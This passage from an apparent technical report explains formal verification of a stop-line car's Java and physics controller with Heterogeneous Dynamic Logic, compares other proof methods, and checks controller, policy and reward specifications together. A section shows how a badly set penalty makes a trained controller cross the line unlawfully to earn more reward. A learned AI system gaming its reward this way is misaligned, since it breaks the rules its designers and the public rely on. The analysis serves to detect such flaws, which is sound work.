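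In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber and colleagues construct a logic, HDL, that can state and prove such claims. HDL combines program logics using a design borrowed from SMT solvers, which combine separate procedures for integers, arrays and other data to decide formulas that mention several of them. HDL accepts any two program logics that meet a short list of conditions, whereas VerSAILLE and Vehicle connect a network to a proof about its surroundings.

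### What each logic must supply

A logic that meets the conditions is called a dynamic theory. It has a set of states, variables, programs and atoms, which are formulas without connectives, such as x ≤ s. For each state, the theory fixes the value of every variable, which atoms are true, and which states each program can lead to. The main conditions are as follows.

- For any two states, there is a third that takes some of its variables' values from the first and the rest from the second.
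- Each atom and each program depends on only finitely many variables.
- If two states give every variable the same value, programs treat them alike.

The first condition rules out hidden connections between variables. Suppose a theory had variables for the position x, the line s and the distance d, and allowed only states in which d = s − x. No state could then combine x = 12 and s = 20 with d = 5, so the theory would fail the condition. The engineer has to write d = s − x as a formula instead, which a proof can use and a reviewer can see.

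The logic must also have a sound proof system. HDL doesn't analyze the internals of individual programs, so each logic's own tool has to prove what those programs do.

Teuber and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to check that dL is a dynamic theory. They also treat Java dynamic logic as a dynamic theory, but they do not list it among the instances they checked in Isabelle.

### Lifting and combining

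Lifting adds new kinds of program to a dynamic theory. One lifting adds arbitrary assignments such as x := \*, and another adds tests, sequences, choices and loops. Together they turn a theory with only integer assignments, such as x := x + 1, into a small programming language. The lifted theory is also a dynamic theory, and all the old proofs still hold in it. It also gains general proof rules for the new constructs, such as induction for loops.

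Combination takes two dynamic theories and pairs their states. For the car, a combined state consists of the Java program's memory and the car's physical state. A Java program changes only the first part and a differential equation only the second. At this point the two halves have nothing to do with each other, so the engineer adds atoms that mention variables from both. Teuber and colleagues use two:

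- equal(m, r) is true if the Java integer m and the real number r are the same number;
- round(m, r) is true if m − 0.5 < r ≤ m + 0.5, so that m is r rounded to a whole number.

These atoms also pass information between the halves. The program a := \*; ?equal(acc, 100a) in effect copies the controller's decision into the physics by giving the physical acceleration a an arbitrary value and continuing only if 100a matches the Java variable acc.

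The final step lifts the combined theory. Because the lifting comes last, a single loop can contain both Java programs and differential equations.

Under the reuse rule, if KeY proves a formula that contains only Java's vocabulary, the formula also holds in the combined theory, because its truth depends only on the Java half of the state. The same is true of KeYmaera X and the physical half. For example, KeY can prove y > 0 → y ≥ 1 for a Java integer y, and this remains true in the combined theory. It does not apply to the car's distance from the line, which is a real-valued variable of the other theory. The integer prover wrongly derived a metre of free road by treating that distance as an integer.

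### A Java controller and a moving car

In the case study, a Java method reads the speed and the distance to the stop sign, and stores an acceleration in acc. Its values are in hundredths of a unit, so distances are in centimetres. The table shows how its variables relate to the physical ones, using the numbers for the stop-line car.

| Quantity | Physics | Java | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the line | s − x = 17.346 m | p = 1735 | Rounded |
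| Speed | v = 10 m/s | v = 1000 | Rounded |
| Chosen acceleration | a = 2 m/s² | acc = 200 | Exact |
| Greatest acceleration | A = 2 m/s² | A = 200 | Exact |
| Full braking | B = 5 m/s² | B = −500 | Exact, sign reversed |
| Decision interval | T = 0.5 s | T = 50 | Exact |

B is positive in the physics, where it measures how hard the car can brake, but negative in Java, where it is an acceleration. The link is therefore equal(B, −100B), with Java's B first and the physical B second.

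The claim about the whole system is

coupled start → [(ctrl; a := \*; ?equal(acc, 100a); env; p := \*; v := \*; ?coupling)\*] x ≤ s,

where *ctrl* is the Java method, *env* the physics, and *coupling* says that p and Java's v are the rounded distance and speed. "Coupled start" requires the constants to have the right signs, the stopping point to be at or before the line, and every link in the table to hold except the one for the chosen acceleration. The test ?equal(acc, 100a) sets up that link in each round.

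In KeY, Teuber and colleagues proved that the method always chooses an acceleration between B and A, leaves the constants unchanged, and brakes fully if

10⁴(v + 1)² + (A − B)T(AT + 200(v + 1)) > −2 · 10⁴ · B(p − 1).

Apart from the +1 and −1, this is the familiar braking rule in Java's units, with the fractions multiplied out. The KeY proof also covers integer overflow, which a proof in dL would miss. Suppose a programmer evaluated this condition with 32-bit integers when the car is at 10 m/s and 10 m from the line. The left side should be 17,377,010,000 and the right side 9,990,000,000, so the car should brake. Neither number fits into 32 bits, so Java would wrap them to 197,140,816 and 1,400,065,408, and the car would not brake.

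They proved in KeYmaera X that one round of physics keeps the stopping point at or before the line if the acceleration obeys the braking rule. The joint proof then goes as follows.

1. It uses "coupled start" as the invariant of the loop.
2. The KeY result describes the controller's decision. The facts about the car's position and speed still hold afterwards, because a Java method cannot change physical variables.
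3. Arithmetic shows that a decision that meets the Java condition also obeys the physical braking rule. This step needs both vocabularies.
4. The KeYmaera X result covers the car's movement, which leaves the Java variables as they were.
5. The controller takes new readings, which restores the coupling. The invariant therefore holds after the round, and by induction after any number of rounds.

A machine checked both component proofs and the arithmetic in step 3, and Isabelle checked the general rules. But Teuber and colleagues combined the pieces by hand. They say that practical proofs of this kind soon become too large to combine this way, and they plan to turn their Isabelle development into a tool.

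### Why rounding needs a margin

At 10 m/s, the car needs 17.35 m to accelerate for half a second and then stop. Suppose the true distance is 17.346 m and the controller reads 1,735 cm. The car must brake now, but without the +1 and −1, both sides of the Java condition equal 17,350,000,000. The left side is not greater than the right, so the controller may accelerate.

If it does, the car covers 5.25 m in the half second and reaches 11 m/s with 12.096 m left. It now needs 12.1 m to stop, so even with full braking it comes to rest 4 mm past the line.

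The speed reading is also rounded, which increases the possible overshoot. A car at 10.005 m/s also reads as 1000, but it needs about 17.364 m to stop. If the true distance is just over 17.345 m, which still reads as 1735, the car can overshoot by almost 19 mm.

The margins remove the problem because rounding changes a reading by at most half a unit. The true distance is therefore always more than p − 1 and the true speed always less than v + 1, so the controller brakes early rather than late. With the margins, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes whenever the distance reading is 1,738 cm or less, which is a few centimetres earlier than necessary.

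The claim x ≤ s is false of this car, even though a few millimetres hardly matter at a stop line, so it cannot be correctly proved for the controller without margins. If we assumed that the controller reads the exact distance, we could complete the proof but would miss the error.

### Mistakes in the links

Neither KeY nor KeYmaera X checks the links between the two vocabularies, so a mistake in a link can go undetected in both component proofs and can even make the joint proof easier.

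If an engineer overlooks the sign and writes equal(B, 100B), no state satisfies "coupled start", because the Java premises require Java's B to be negative and the physical premises require the other B to be positive. An implication with an impossible premise is always true, so the safety claim then holds for every controller, including one that never brakes. Showing that one state satisfies the premise is enough to rule this out, and the values in the table, with x = 0 and s = 17.346, give such a state.

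Using equal instead of round for the distance and speed is harder to notice. A test discards every execution that fails it, so the claim would cover only rounds that begin and end at a whole number of centimetres and of centimetres per second. The car at 17.346 m would no longer be part of the claim, and the controller without margins would be provably safe. The formula

⟨p := \*; v := \*; ?coupling⟩ true

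exposes the mistake. It says that the controller can read *something* in the present state. With round it is true at 17.346 m, and with equal it is false.

The paper itself contains a third slip. The main text links p to 100(s − x), but the full proof in the appendix has 100(x − s). With the appendix formula, a car 12 m before the line reads −1,200 cm and brakes, as it does at every other distance before the line. The safety claim is still true, so proving it doesn't reveal the error. As with the sign error in Platzer's survey, finding it requires checking whether the car can get near the line.

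### What relative completeness promises

Teuber and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, combining two relatively complete logics gives a relatively complete logic. A logic is relatively complete if every valid formula can be proved when any true formula without programs may serve as a premise. When these conditions hold, a failure to prove a true joint claim is not due to a missing rule in the combined logic.

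The theorem assumes that

- each program changes only finitely many variables;
- a formula without programs can describe exactly what each program does;
- a single value can encode a finite sequence of values, which makes it possible to describe a loop by the states it has passed through;
- the linking atoms can compare whole numbers from the two theories.

The last assumption lets a formula express that both halves of the system have gone through the same number of rounds. Without it, the formula could match the controller's tenth decision with the car's ninth movement.

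The theorem assumes a hypothetical oracle that supplies the true formulas containing no programs. Tarski's algorithm could serve as this oracle for real arithmetic alone, but the Java half adds integer arithmetic, for which no such algorithm exists. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable invariant can be written down, and someone still has to find it. Unlike the proof rules, the theorem has been proved only on paper.

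HDL's conditions also prevent it from handling some systems directly. The range of values a variable can take must stay fixed, but programs may create new objects as they run. The usual workaround is to include all possible objects from the start, along with a predicate that holds for those that exist.

### Embedding the logics in higher-order logic

Another approach is to define every logic inside one very expressive logic. Higher-order logic, which Isabelle/HOL uses, can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual objects. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) does this for deontic logic. As in the translation of deontic logic into first-order logic, a statement such as *cross* becomes a property of situations, but here O is a function that turns one property into another, and users can change its definition inside the prover.

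*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) builds a framework called LogiKEy on this idea. Its users can vary the deontic logic itself and compare the consequences. For example, the four sensible rules about reporting contradict each other in standard deontic logic. A policy's author could replace the definition of O with one from a dyadic logic, in which a duty depends on a condition, and see whether the contradiction disappears. The 2018 experiments include embeddings of both logics, and *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) continues the work on conditional duties.

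This approach requires work up front. The LogiKEy paper says that representing a deontic logic in higher-order logic is "far from straightforward", and each embedding needs a proof that it is faithful. For the car's controller, someone would have to define the meaning of Java inside Isabelle and could not simply carry over the finished KeY proof.

### Translating everything into one language

Software verification often uses an intermediate language such as Boogie, Why3 or Viper. A translator turns each source program into the intermediate language, and one set of tools then does the proving. This works well for programming languages that store and change data in similar ways. According to Teuber and colleagues, however, differential equations have no natural encoding in these intermediate languages.

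Another approach is to rewrite the controller as a program in dL, as researchers have done for industrial controllers. This gives a single proof in a single tool, but the proof is about the translation, not the original program. If the translator turns Java's integers into real numbers, rounding and overflow disappear. The controller without margins then becomes the idealised *ctrl* from the first dL proof, which is safe. A careful translator could add rounding explicitly, but the program would be longer and look less like the Java code.

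### Unifying Theories of Programming

Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), which the computer scientist Tony Hoare helped to develop, gives different languages a common kind of meaning by treating every program as a relation between possible observations before and after it runs. These observations may include the values of variables, the events so far, whether the program has finished, and which events it currently refuses.

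RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, has a semantics of this kind. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) adds neural networks to it. Each neuron becomes a small process that receives numbers from the previous layer and sends one on, so the network and the ordinary software have the same kind of semantics. A network replaces an existing controller that works in cycles and has no memory, and the engineer proves that their outputs never differ by more than ε. The case study does this for the controller that balances a Segway. Isabelle handles the proof about the system and calls Marabou to check claims about the network's outputs.

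The original safety proof has to leave room for the tolerance ε, because a system with a small ε can still be unsafe. Suppose a network replaces the stop-line car's controller with ε = 0.1 m/s², and brakes at 4.9 m/s² where the old controller used 5. From 10 m/s, the car needs 10.2 m to stop, so if it starts braking 10 m before the line, it stops 20 cm past it.

*Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024) limits the method to trained, fully connected networks with ReLU or linear activations. The 2023 thesis still required manual translation into UTP. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with tool support.

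Teuber and colleagues object that UTP requires people to rebuild each language's semantics inside the common framework. Doing this for programs with differential equations took considerable effort, whereas the HDL case study used KeY and KeYmaera X unmodified. But with UTP, a machine can check the whole argument in one framework.

### Mixing formulas by fibring

Fibring, which the logician Dov Gabbay proposed, combines the languages of two logics. Neves and colleagues describe the new language as everything one can build from the symbols of both, mixed in any order. Melvin Fitting's 1969 combination of necessity and obligation is an early special case.

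This suits the written policy, which needs both duties and time. In a combination of deontic logic and LTL, one can write

G((cross ∧ ¬wave) → O F report),

which says that after every unlawful crossing the car has a duty to report eventually. The basic combination does not settle how duties and time affect each other. For instance, "the car must report in the next state" does not entail "in the next state, the car must report", and a policy that depends on this step needs an extra axiom.

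Fibring is less useful for the car's physics because it mixes formulas but not programs. It can express "after every run of the controller, after every movement of the car, x ≤ s", with one box from each logic. Each round needs both boxes, so a minute's drive of 120 rounds needs 240. A formula that covers drives of any length needs a loop around both programs, but programs in one logic can't contain programs from the other.

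### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers check each component against its contract, then check that each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption. For the stop-line car, the distance sensor might guarantee readings within 0.5 cm of the true distance, which satisfies the Java controller's assumption that the error is at most 1 cm. Engineers can check this without specifying what the sensor's software and the Java method have in common.

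A group of researchers developed this approach for space robots after observing that no single technique suits every component. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), a simulated Mars rover chooses a safe order in which to visit three waypoints, given the wind and radiation at each, without a human operator. The researchers verified its critical components with different techniques and at different levels of detail. An earlier outline, *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019), expresses the assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic and grades techniques by how much confidence they deserve.

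Contracts can also cover components that nobody can prove anything about. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) allows ordinary software testing for a component whose code is not available. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) adds a contract language, a calculus for combining contracts, and a tool, VANDA, that turns contracts into monitors that watch the running robot for violations. The paper applies this method to a nuclear-store inspection rover that others had designed without the method in mind.

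Teuber and colleagues have three objections to contracts. First, the argument that joins the contracts is usually made outside any program logic, so no proof system covers it. Second, a contract only limits what a component may do. A controller that always brakes satisfies a contract to brake when necessary, so that contract cannot show that the car ever reaches the line. Third, the contract language may be unable to express every condition a proof needs. PolyVer, a recent tool for systems written in several languages, resolves the first objection by giving the whole system a formal meaning, but it has no completeness theorem.

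The objections are sound but matter less in practice than in theory. The KeY result in the HDL case study is itself a contract, with a premise about the method's inputs and a conclusion about its outputs, and it too would hold for a controller that always brakes. HDL could state and prove more, and it supplies rules for joining the contracts, although people still have to apply them by hand. HDL has no way to include evidence from tests, which may be the only evidence available for a camera that has to recognise a police officer's wave. If the argument relies on such a component, the conclusion about the whole car is no more certain than those tests.

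### Choosing an approach

| Situation | Approach | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two program logics with good provers, and components that run in a loop | HDL | The links between variables, and the joining steps done by hand |
| A policy whose deontic logic is still undecided | Embedding in higher-order logic | The proof that the embedding is faithful |
| Several programming languages and no continuous physics | Intermediate language | Whether the translation keeps rounding and overflow |
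| A network that replaces a proven controller in a robot | UTP with RoboChart | Whether the safety proof tolerates an error of ε |
| Duties and time in the same formula | Fibring | The axioms that connect the two |
| Components that can only be tested | Contracts | The evidence behind each promise |

Engineers who cannot decide between HDL and contracts can start with contracts. If they write each contract as "premise → [program] conclusion" and prove it in a suitable tool, they can later reuse the results in an HDL proof. Both approaches depend on the units, signs and rounding of every shared quantity, so engineers should write these down from the beginning.

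## Checking the three specifications together

Even when every component meets its contract, the specifications may demand something that no car can do. One team wrote the controller's guarantee, another the policy and a third the reward, and perhaps nobody has compared them. A joint check has seven steps:

1. Agree on observables that all three specifications can refer to.
2. Express each specification as a condition on runs, where possible.
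3. Consistency: find a run that satisfies all the conditions.
4. Realisability: show that some controller can satisfy them all, whatever the environment does.
5. Entailment: show that what the controller guarantees implies the policy's duties.
6. Non-vacuity: show that the duties hold for a better reason than that they never arise.
7. Reward: show that the highest totals go to runs that meet the other conditions.

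### From three specifications to conditions on runs

For the stop-line car, we need to record only its position x, its speed v, the officer's signal, and whether the operator's server has confirmed a report. We record these each time the controller makes a decision, at most half a second apart. The car cannot reverse, so if it crosses the line between two records, the next one shows x > s. A brief wave from the officer can start and end between two records, so the camera software has to store it until the next decision.

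Let *waved* be true from an officer's wave until she signals the car to stop. As before, *cross* is true in the last state before the car passes the line. The controller's dL formula covers every execution from a safe start, so every recorded run satisfies G¬cross. We require the policy to comply fully, G(cross → waved), so a run with a breach fails even if the breach is repaired.

The reward property compares two crossings, so it does not become a condition on single runs and has to wait until the last step.

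### Consistent but impossible

Suppose the city adds a duty to the policy. Once an officer has waved the car through, it must proceed:

G(waved → F cross).

The controller's guarantee is still G¬cross. A satisfiability checker would report that the two formulas are consistent. If the car never crosses, F cross is false in every state, so the new duty can hold only if *waved* is also false in every state. The pair is therefore equivalent to

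G(¬cross ∧ ¬waved),

and a run in which the car waits and no officer ever waves satisfies it.

But the car does not control the officer. Realisability accounts for this by treating the specification as a game. In each state the environment chooses the officer's signal, then the car chooses whether to cross, and the car wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula. A specification is realisable if the car has a strategy that wins however the officer signals. Here the officer wins by waving once, because the car then breaks its guarantee if it crosses and its duty if it never does.

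Consistency is still worth checking first, because the check takes less computation and an inconsistent specification is unrealisable. The check has to cover all the conditions at once. For example, a delivery task might require F cross, while the policy requires G(cross → waved) and the engineers assume G¬waved because officers never work at that junction. Any two of these conditions are consistent, but no run satisfies all three.

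### Repairing the conflict

We can fix this by weakening the guarantee from G¬cross to G(cross → waved), which is all the policy required. If we assume the car can cross at any moment, the new pair is realisable, because the car can cross as soon as the officer waves.

The physical car may be 100 m away at that point. If the officer signals it to stop a second later and never waves again, the car has a duty to cross and no lawful way of doing so. The duty should therefore lapse when the permission does:

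G(waved → F(cross ∨ ¬waved)).

The purely logical version of the game did not reveal this problem because it allowed moves that the physical car cannot make. If a car that can cross at will has no winning strategy, the physical car has none either, but a winning strategy in the logical game may be physically impossible.

The repair also reopens the dL proof. The old formula ends in x ≤ s, which every lawful crossing now violates, and its program contains no officer. We need a variable w for the signal, which the environment sets to 0 or 1 before each decision, and a variable g that records whether the car had permission when it committed itself to crossing. The new claim is

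safe start ∧ g = 0 → [(w := \*; ?(w = 0 ∨ w = 1); ctrl₂; env)\*] (x ≤ s ∨ g = 1).

If the car's stopping point is at or before the line, the new controller program, *ctrl₂*, sets g to 0 and then either follows the old braking rule or, if w = 1, sets g to 1 and chooses any acceleration between −B and A. If the stopping point is already past the line, *ctrl₂* leaves g unchanged and may choose any acceleration.

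The new invariant is that either the stopping point is at or before the line, or g = 1. There are three cases to check. If the car followed the old rule, its stopping point has not passed the line, by the old proof. If it used the officer's permission, g is 1. If its stopping point was already past the line before the round, then g was 1 by the invariant, and it has not changed. Because *ctrl₂* resets g whenever the car can still stop, a car that is waved through but stays put cannot use the same permission later.

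The new guarantee still does not quite match the policy. Suppose the car is 6 m from the line and travelling at 10 m/s when the officer signals it to stop. It needs 10 m to stop, so it crosses with g = 1 but with *waved* false. A camera that recognises the signal half a second late has a similar effect. The policy's owner could decide that a stop signal counts only if the car can still obey it. If not, the car must approach slowly enough that it can always stop before the line.

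The network also needs an input for the officer's signal, and its condition ψ has changed, so the network verifier has to run again. If the controller is written in Java, the joint proof must link w to the program variable that stores the signal.

None of this proves the duty to proceed, since a car that never moves also satisfies x ≤ s ∨ g = 1. *ctrl₂* permits the car to go but does not require it to, so the engineer has to narrow the program until it accelerates at A whenever w = 1. The duty also needs a deadline, because dL allows rounds in which no time passes, and a run of only such rounds never reaches the line. A car at rest 4 m from the line takes 2 s to reach it at 2 m/s². For cars within 4 m, the engineer can therefore add a clock u that times the current wave and prove that u ≥ 3 → x > s holds after every round.

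### Entailment and vacuity

One formula entails another exactly when the first is inconsistent with the negation of the second, so the tool that checks consistency can also check entailment. The table compares the two controller guarantees with the policy's duties.

| Duty | Old guarantee, G¬cross | Repaired guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cross only when waved through | Holds because the car never crosses | Holds, and some runs contain a lawful crossing |
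| Stop and report after an unlawful crossing | Holds because the duty never arises | Holds because the duty never arises |
| Proceed when waved through | Fails | Holds if the deadline proof succeeds |

A formula holds vacuously when part of it makes no difference to the result. To test for this, we replace that part with something stronger and check again. Replacing *waved* with "false" turns G(cross → waved) into G¬cross. A car with the old guarantee passes both versions, so the officer's signal had no effect on the first result. With the repaired guarantee, G¬cross fails. The engineer can also ask the tool for a run that satisfies F(cross ∧ waved), in which the car crosses lawfully, and show it to the policy's owner.

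The duty to stop and report is vacuous in both columns, which is harmless only while the proof's assumptions hold. If the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s², the car may cross unlawfully and must then stop and report. It makes sense to check this duty separately, with the car starting a metre past the line without permission.

Assumptions can make a claim vacuous too. A developer could rescue the original, impossible pair by assuming that no officer ever waves:

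G¬waved → (G¬cross ∧ G(waved → F cross)).

A parked car satisfies this formula, so the formula is realisable. But if an officer waves, the premise is false and the formula allows the car to do anything, including crossing before she appears. Anyone who adds an assumption about the environment should therefore be able to say how they know it is true.

### Does the reward agree?

Suppose crossing the line earns 10 points, each step of waiting deducts 1, and an unlawful crossing deducts a further 5. At the moment of crossing, a lawful crossing scores 10 and an unlawful one 5, so the property "lawful scores above unlawful" holds.

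The officer waves after 8 steps. A car that waits for her earns 10 − 8 = 2 in total, while a car that crosses unlawfully at once earns 10 − 5 = 5. Training that maximises the total will therefore produce a car that crosses unlawfully. The property is true, but it concerns single crossings, whereas training maximises the total over the whole run, including the wait.

Let p be the penalty for crossing unlawfully and n the number of steps before the officer waves. Waiting earns 10 − n and crossing unlawfully at once earns 10 − p, so the penalty is large enough to make waiting better exactly when p > n.

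| Penalty | Wait 8 steps and cross lawfully | Cross unlawfully at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 |

The 10 points for crossing cancel out, so a larger reward for reaching the other side would not help.

If the wait has no upper limit, no finite penalty ensures that waiting always earns more than crossing unlawfully. A penalty of 100 is enough for waits of up to 99 steps, which is just under 50 seconds at two decisions per second. If the officer takes 101 steps, waiting earns −91 and crossing unlawfully earns −90. For any larger penalty, a long enough wait still reverses the ranking.

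The length of the wait is usually unknown in advance, which sometimes helps. If the officer waves with probability 1/8 at each step, the expected remaining wait is always 8 steps, so any penalty above 8 is enough even though some waits are much longer. But the designer has to know that probability, or at least a lower bound on it. If there is some chance that no officer will ever come, waiting forever has an expected total reward of minus infinity, so the best controller eventually gives up and crosses unlawfully, whatever the penalty. Discounting would limit the total reward lost by waiting, but it can distort the task in other ways.

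A better repair is to deduct reward for waiting only after the officer has waved the car through. This also fits the policy, under which the car has no duty to proceed before then. A car that crosses as soon as it is waved through then earns 10, however late the officer arrives. The penalty for crossing unlawfully should then be more than 10. With the original penalty of 5, a car that is never waved through would earn 5 by crossing and 0 by waiting. With a penalty of 11, it would earn −1 by crossing.

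In a larger example, the designer can make the comparison by solving two optimisation problems on the same model of the road and the officer. The first finds the highest expected total reward for a car that never crosses unlawfully, and the second finds it for a car that always does. In the original example the answers are 2 and 5, so the reward fails. If the first answer is higher, the designer also learns the margin, which matters for what follows.

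### From a reward to behaviour

A reward that ranks every lawful run above every unlawful one determines what an ideal learner would do, but training may stop well short of that ideal, so the car may still break the law. To draw a conclusion about the car's behaviour, we also need a claim about how close the trained controller comes to the highest possible total reward.

In the example with a fixed wait of 8 steps, lawful runs earn at most 2 and unlawful ones at most 10 − p. If a controller crosses unlawfully with probability q, its expected total is at most

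2 − q(p − 8).

Suppose we know that its expected total is within ε of the best, so it is at least 2 − ε. Then, for p above 8,

q ≤ ε/(p − 8).

With ε = 0.1 and a penalty of 9, we can conclude only that the car crosses unlawfully at most one time in ten. A penalty of 18 lowers this limit to one in a hundred, and a limit of one in a million would require a penalty of 100,008.

With such a large penalty, however, ε is hard to establish by testing. A controller that crosses unlawfully once in a million drives loses 0.1 points on average, but 10,000 test drives have only about a 1% chance of including such a crossing. If they don't include one, the measured average won't reflect the loss. The learning algorithm usually can't supply ε either, given the limits of finite training that Yang and colleagues proved.

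A direct proof that the controller is safe avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The reward then affects only which of the permitted actions the car takes. If software overrides every unlawful command to cross, even the faulty reward with a penalty of 5 might do little harm. The network would output the command to cross at every step, and the car would go as soon as the override allowed it.

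Results may be worse on more complicated tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents built on language models. It highlights an experiment on agents that carry out transactions, where blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the agents complete the task safely. A blocked agent still has to find a permitted way to finish, and its training may not have prepared it for that. There may also be no permitted way, which a realisability check could have shown beforehand.

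### What the checks cost

The checks differ enormously in their worst-case cost.

| Check | Logic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, entailment, vacuity | LTL with true-or-false symbols | PSPACE-complete |
| Realisability | LTL with true-or-false symbols | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Conditions on one decision or one pair of inputs | Real arithmetic | Decidable, doubly exponential in the number of variables |
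| The controller's guarantee | dL | Undecidable |

Sistla and Clarke proved in the 1980s that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. Realisability is harder because the tool has to find a strategy that works against every environment, while satisfiability requires only one run that satisfies the formula. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that the time required for realisability can grow doubly exponentially. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits at n = 10.

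These are worst cases, and the formulas for the stop-line car have so few symbols that a tool could check them almost immediately. Larger policies can often use a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), in which assumptions and guarantees consist of starting conditions, rules for single steps and requirements that something happen infinitely often. The time then grows polynomially with the number of states in the game, which can double with each additional symbol. The duty to proceed fits this form with one extra symbol that records whether the duty is outstanding.

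For dL, no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid, and no proof system can prove all the valid ones. A loop that adds 1 to a variable is enough to define the whole numbers, so dL has all the difficulties of integer arithmetic. Temporal formulas over real-valued variables have a similar problem, since they can describe a counter that changes from one state to the next. The procedure therefore begins with true-or-false symbols. Finding the conflict over the officer's wave takes a few lines with those symbols, whereas an engineer who started with the dL proof might finish it before discovering that the guarantee was the wrong one.

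### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for such work. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the car's dL proof, *env* is the world model, x ≤ s is the safety specification, and KeYmaera X and a network verifier together serve as the verifier. The framework also allows weaker results, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

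A shared world model would help with the joint check, because all three specifications would have to refer to the same observables, but it would not by itself reveal the conflict over the officer's wave. A verifier given only G¬cross would approve a car that can never fulfil its duty to proceed.

Critics doubt that the Guaranteed Safe AI framework can deliver guarantees about the real world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares it with structural engineering, where models of physical forces help engineers estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges. According to the post, the framework goes far beyond this by adding a formal safety specification, which its supporters hope will yield very strong proofs. The comparison also fits the car, whose proof relies on an engineering estimate of the braking rate.

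In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of formal verification replies that developers should design systems whose safety can be verified. This is a good answer to worries about undecidability. No algorithm can decide every dL formula, but the stop-line car has a short proof because someone chose a braking rule with a simple invariant. The reply is a weaker answer to doubts about the specification, because a system designed for easy verification can still have a guarantee that conflicts with its policy.

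The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. It describes a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. Checking consistency, realisability and entailment helps only with the gap between the properties and the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports an earlier problem, which is that translations of rules into logic have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. None of the approaches it reviews is at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in the meaning of the rules and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

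### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build tools of this kind is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027.

The programme originally planned to spend £18 million on developing specialised machine learning and aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and put the money into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since handed the programme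 to Nora Ammann, as ARIA (2026) reported in April. A month later, Ammann wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The theoretical part of the programme comes closest to the problem of the three specifications. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation for expressing and combining many modelling languages, including those for discrete software, continuous physics, chance and neural networks. This resembles Unifying Theories of Programming, but would cover a much wider range of systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work on a theory of specification languages, on certificates for temporal logic, and on a quantitative logic for verified machine learning. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of the researchers behind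 Vehicle, leads the last of these with Robert Atkey.

One kind of specification Ammann considers is an upper limit on how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes than if the system had done nothing. For the car, this could limit how much more likely a collision at the junction is when the car drives than when it stays parked. Like the reward property, this specification compares two situations, so it isn't a condition on a single run.

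The planned software would store models, specifications and proofs in a database that checks proofs as people add them. When two versions conflict, it would identify the violated constraint rather than just the lines of text that differ. This would help if the policy's owner added the duty to proceed while an engineer was working on the controller. But if the database tested only for consistency, it would miss the conflict and accept both G¬cross and G(waved → F cross).

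Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proving, and says that as this work grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Another part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These methods should find cases like a run in which an officer waves at a car that has guaranteed never to cross. The programme also funds work on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable, which can't be settled by checking specifications for consistency.

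The first applications, in cybersecurity, will not test much of this. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, which has no learned reward and whose rules are much easier to state precisely than a traffic policy. ARIA is currently inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Ammann cites an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a June 2026 report by RAND, a US research organisation, examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. ARIA plans to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as the tools mature, and Ammann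 leaves open how quickly that can happen.

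## Checking that the proof describes the running system

The stop-line car can still cross the line even if a theorem prover has accepted every proof about it, because the proofs are about a description of the car. The description assumes exact numbers, continuous time and drives that can last forever, while the actual car rounds its numbers, reads its sensors at intervals and produces finite logs. Its brakes and the traffic around it may also behave differently from the equations.

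### Exact numbers and machine numbers

Network verifiers usually treat a network as a function on the real numbers. The computer in the car uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds after every operation. Single precision has no exact representation of 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, it therefore gets

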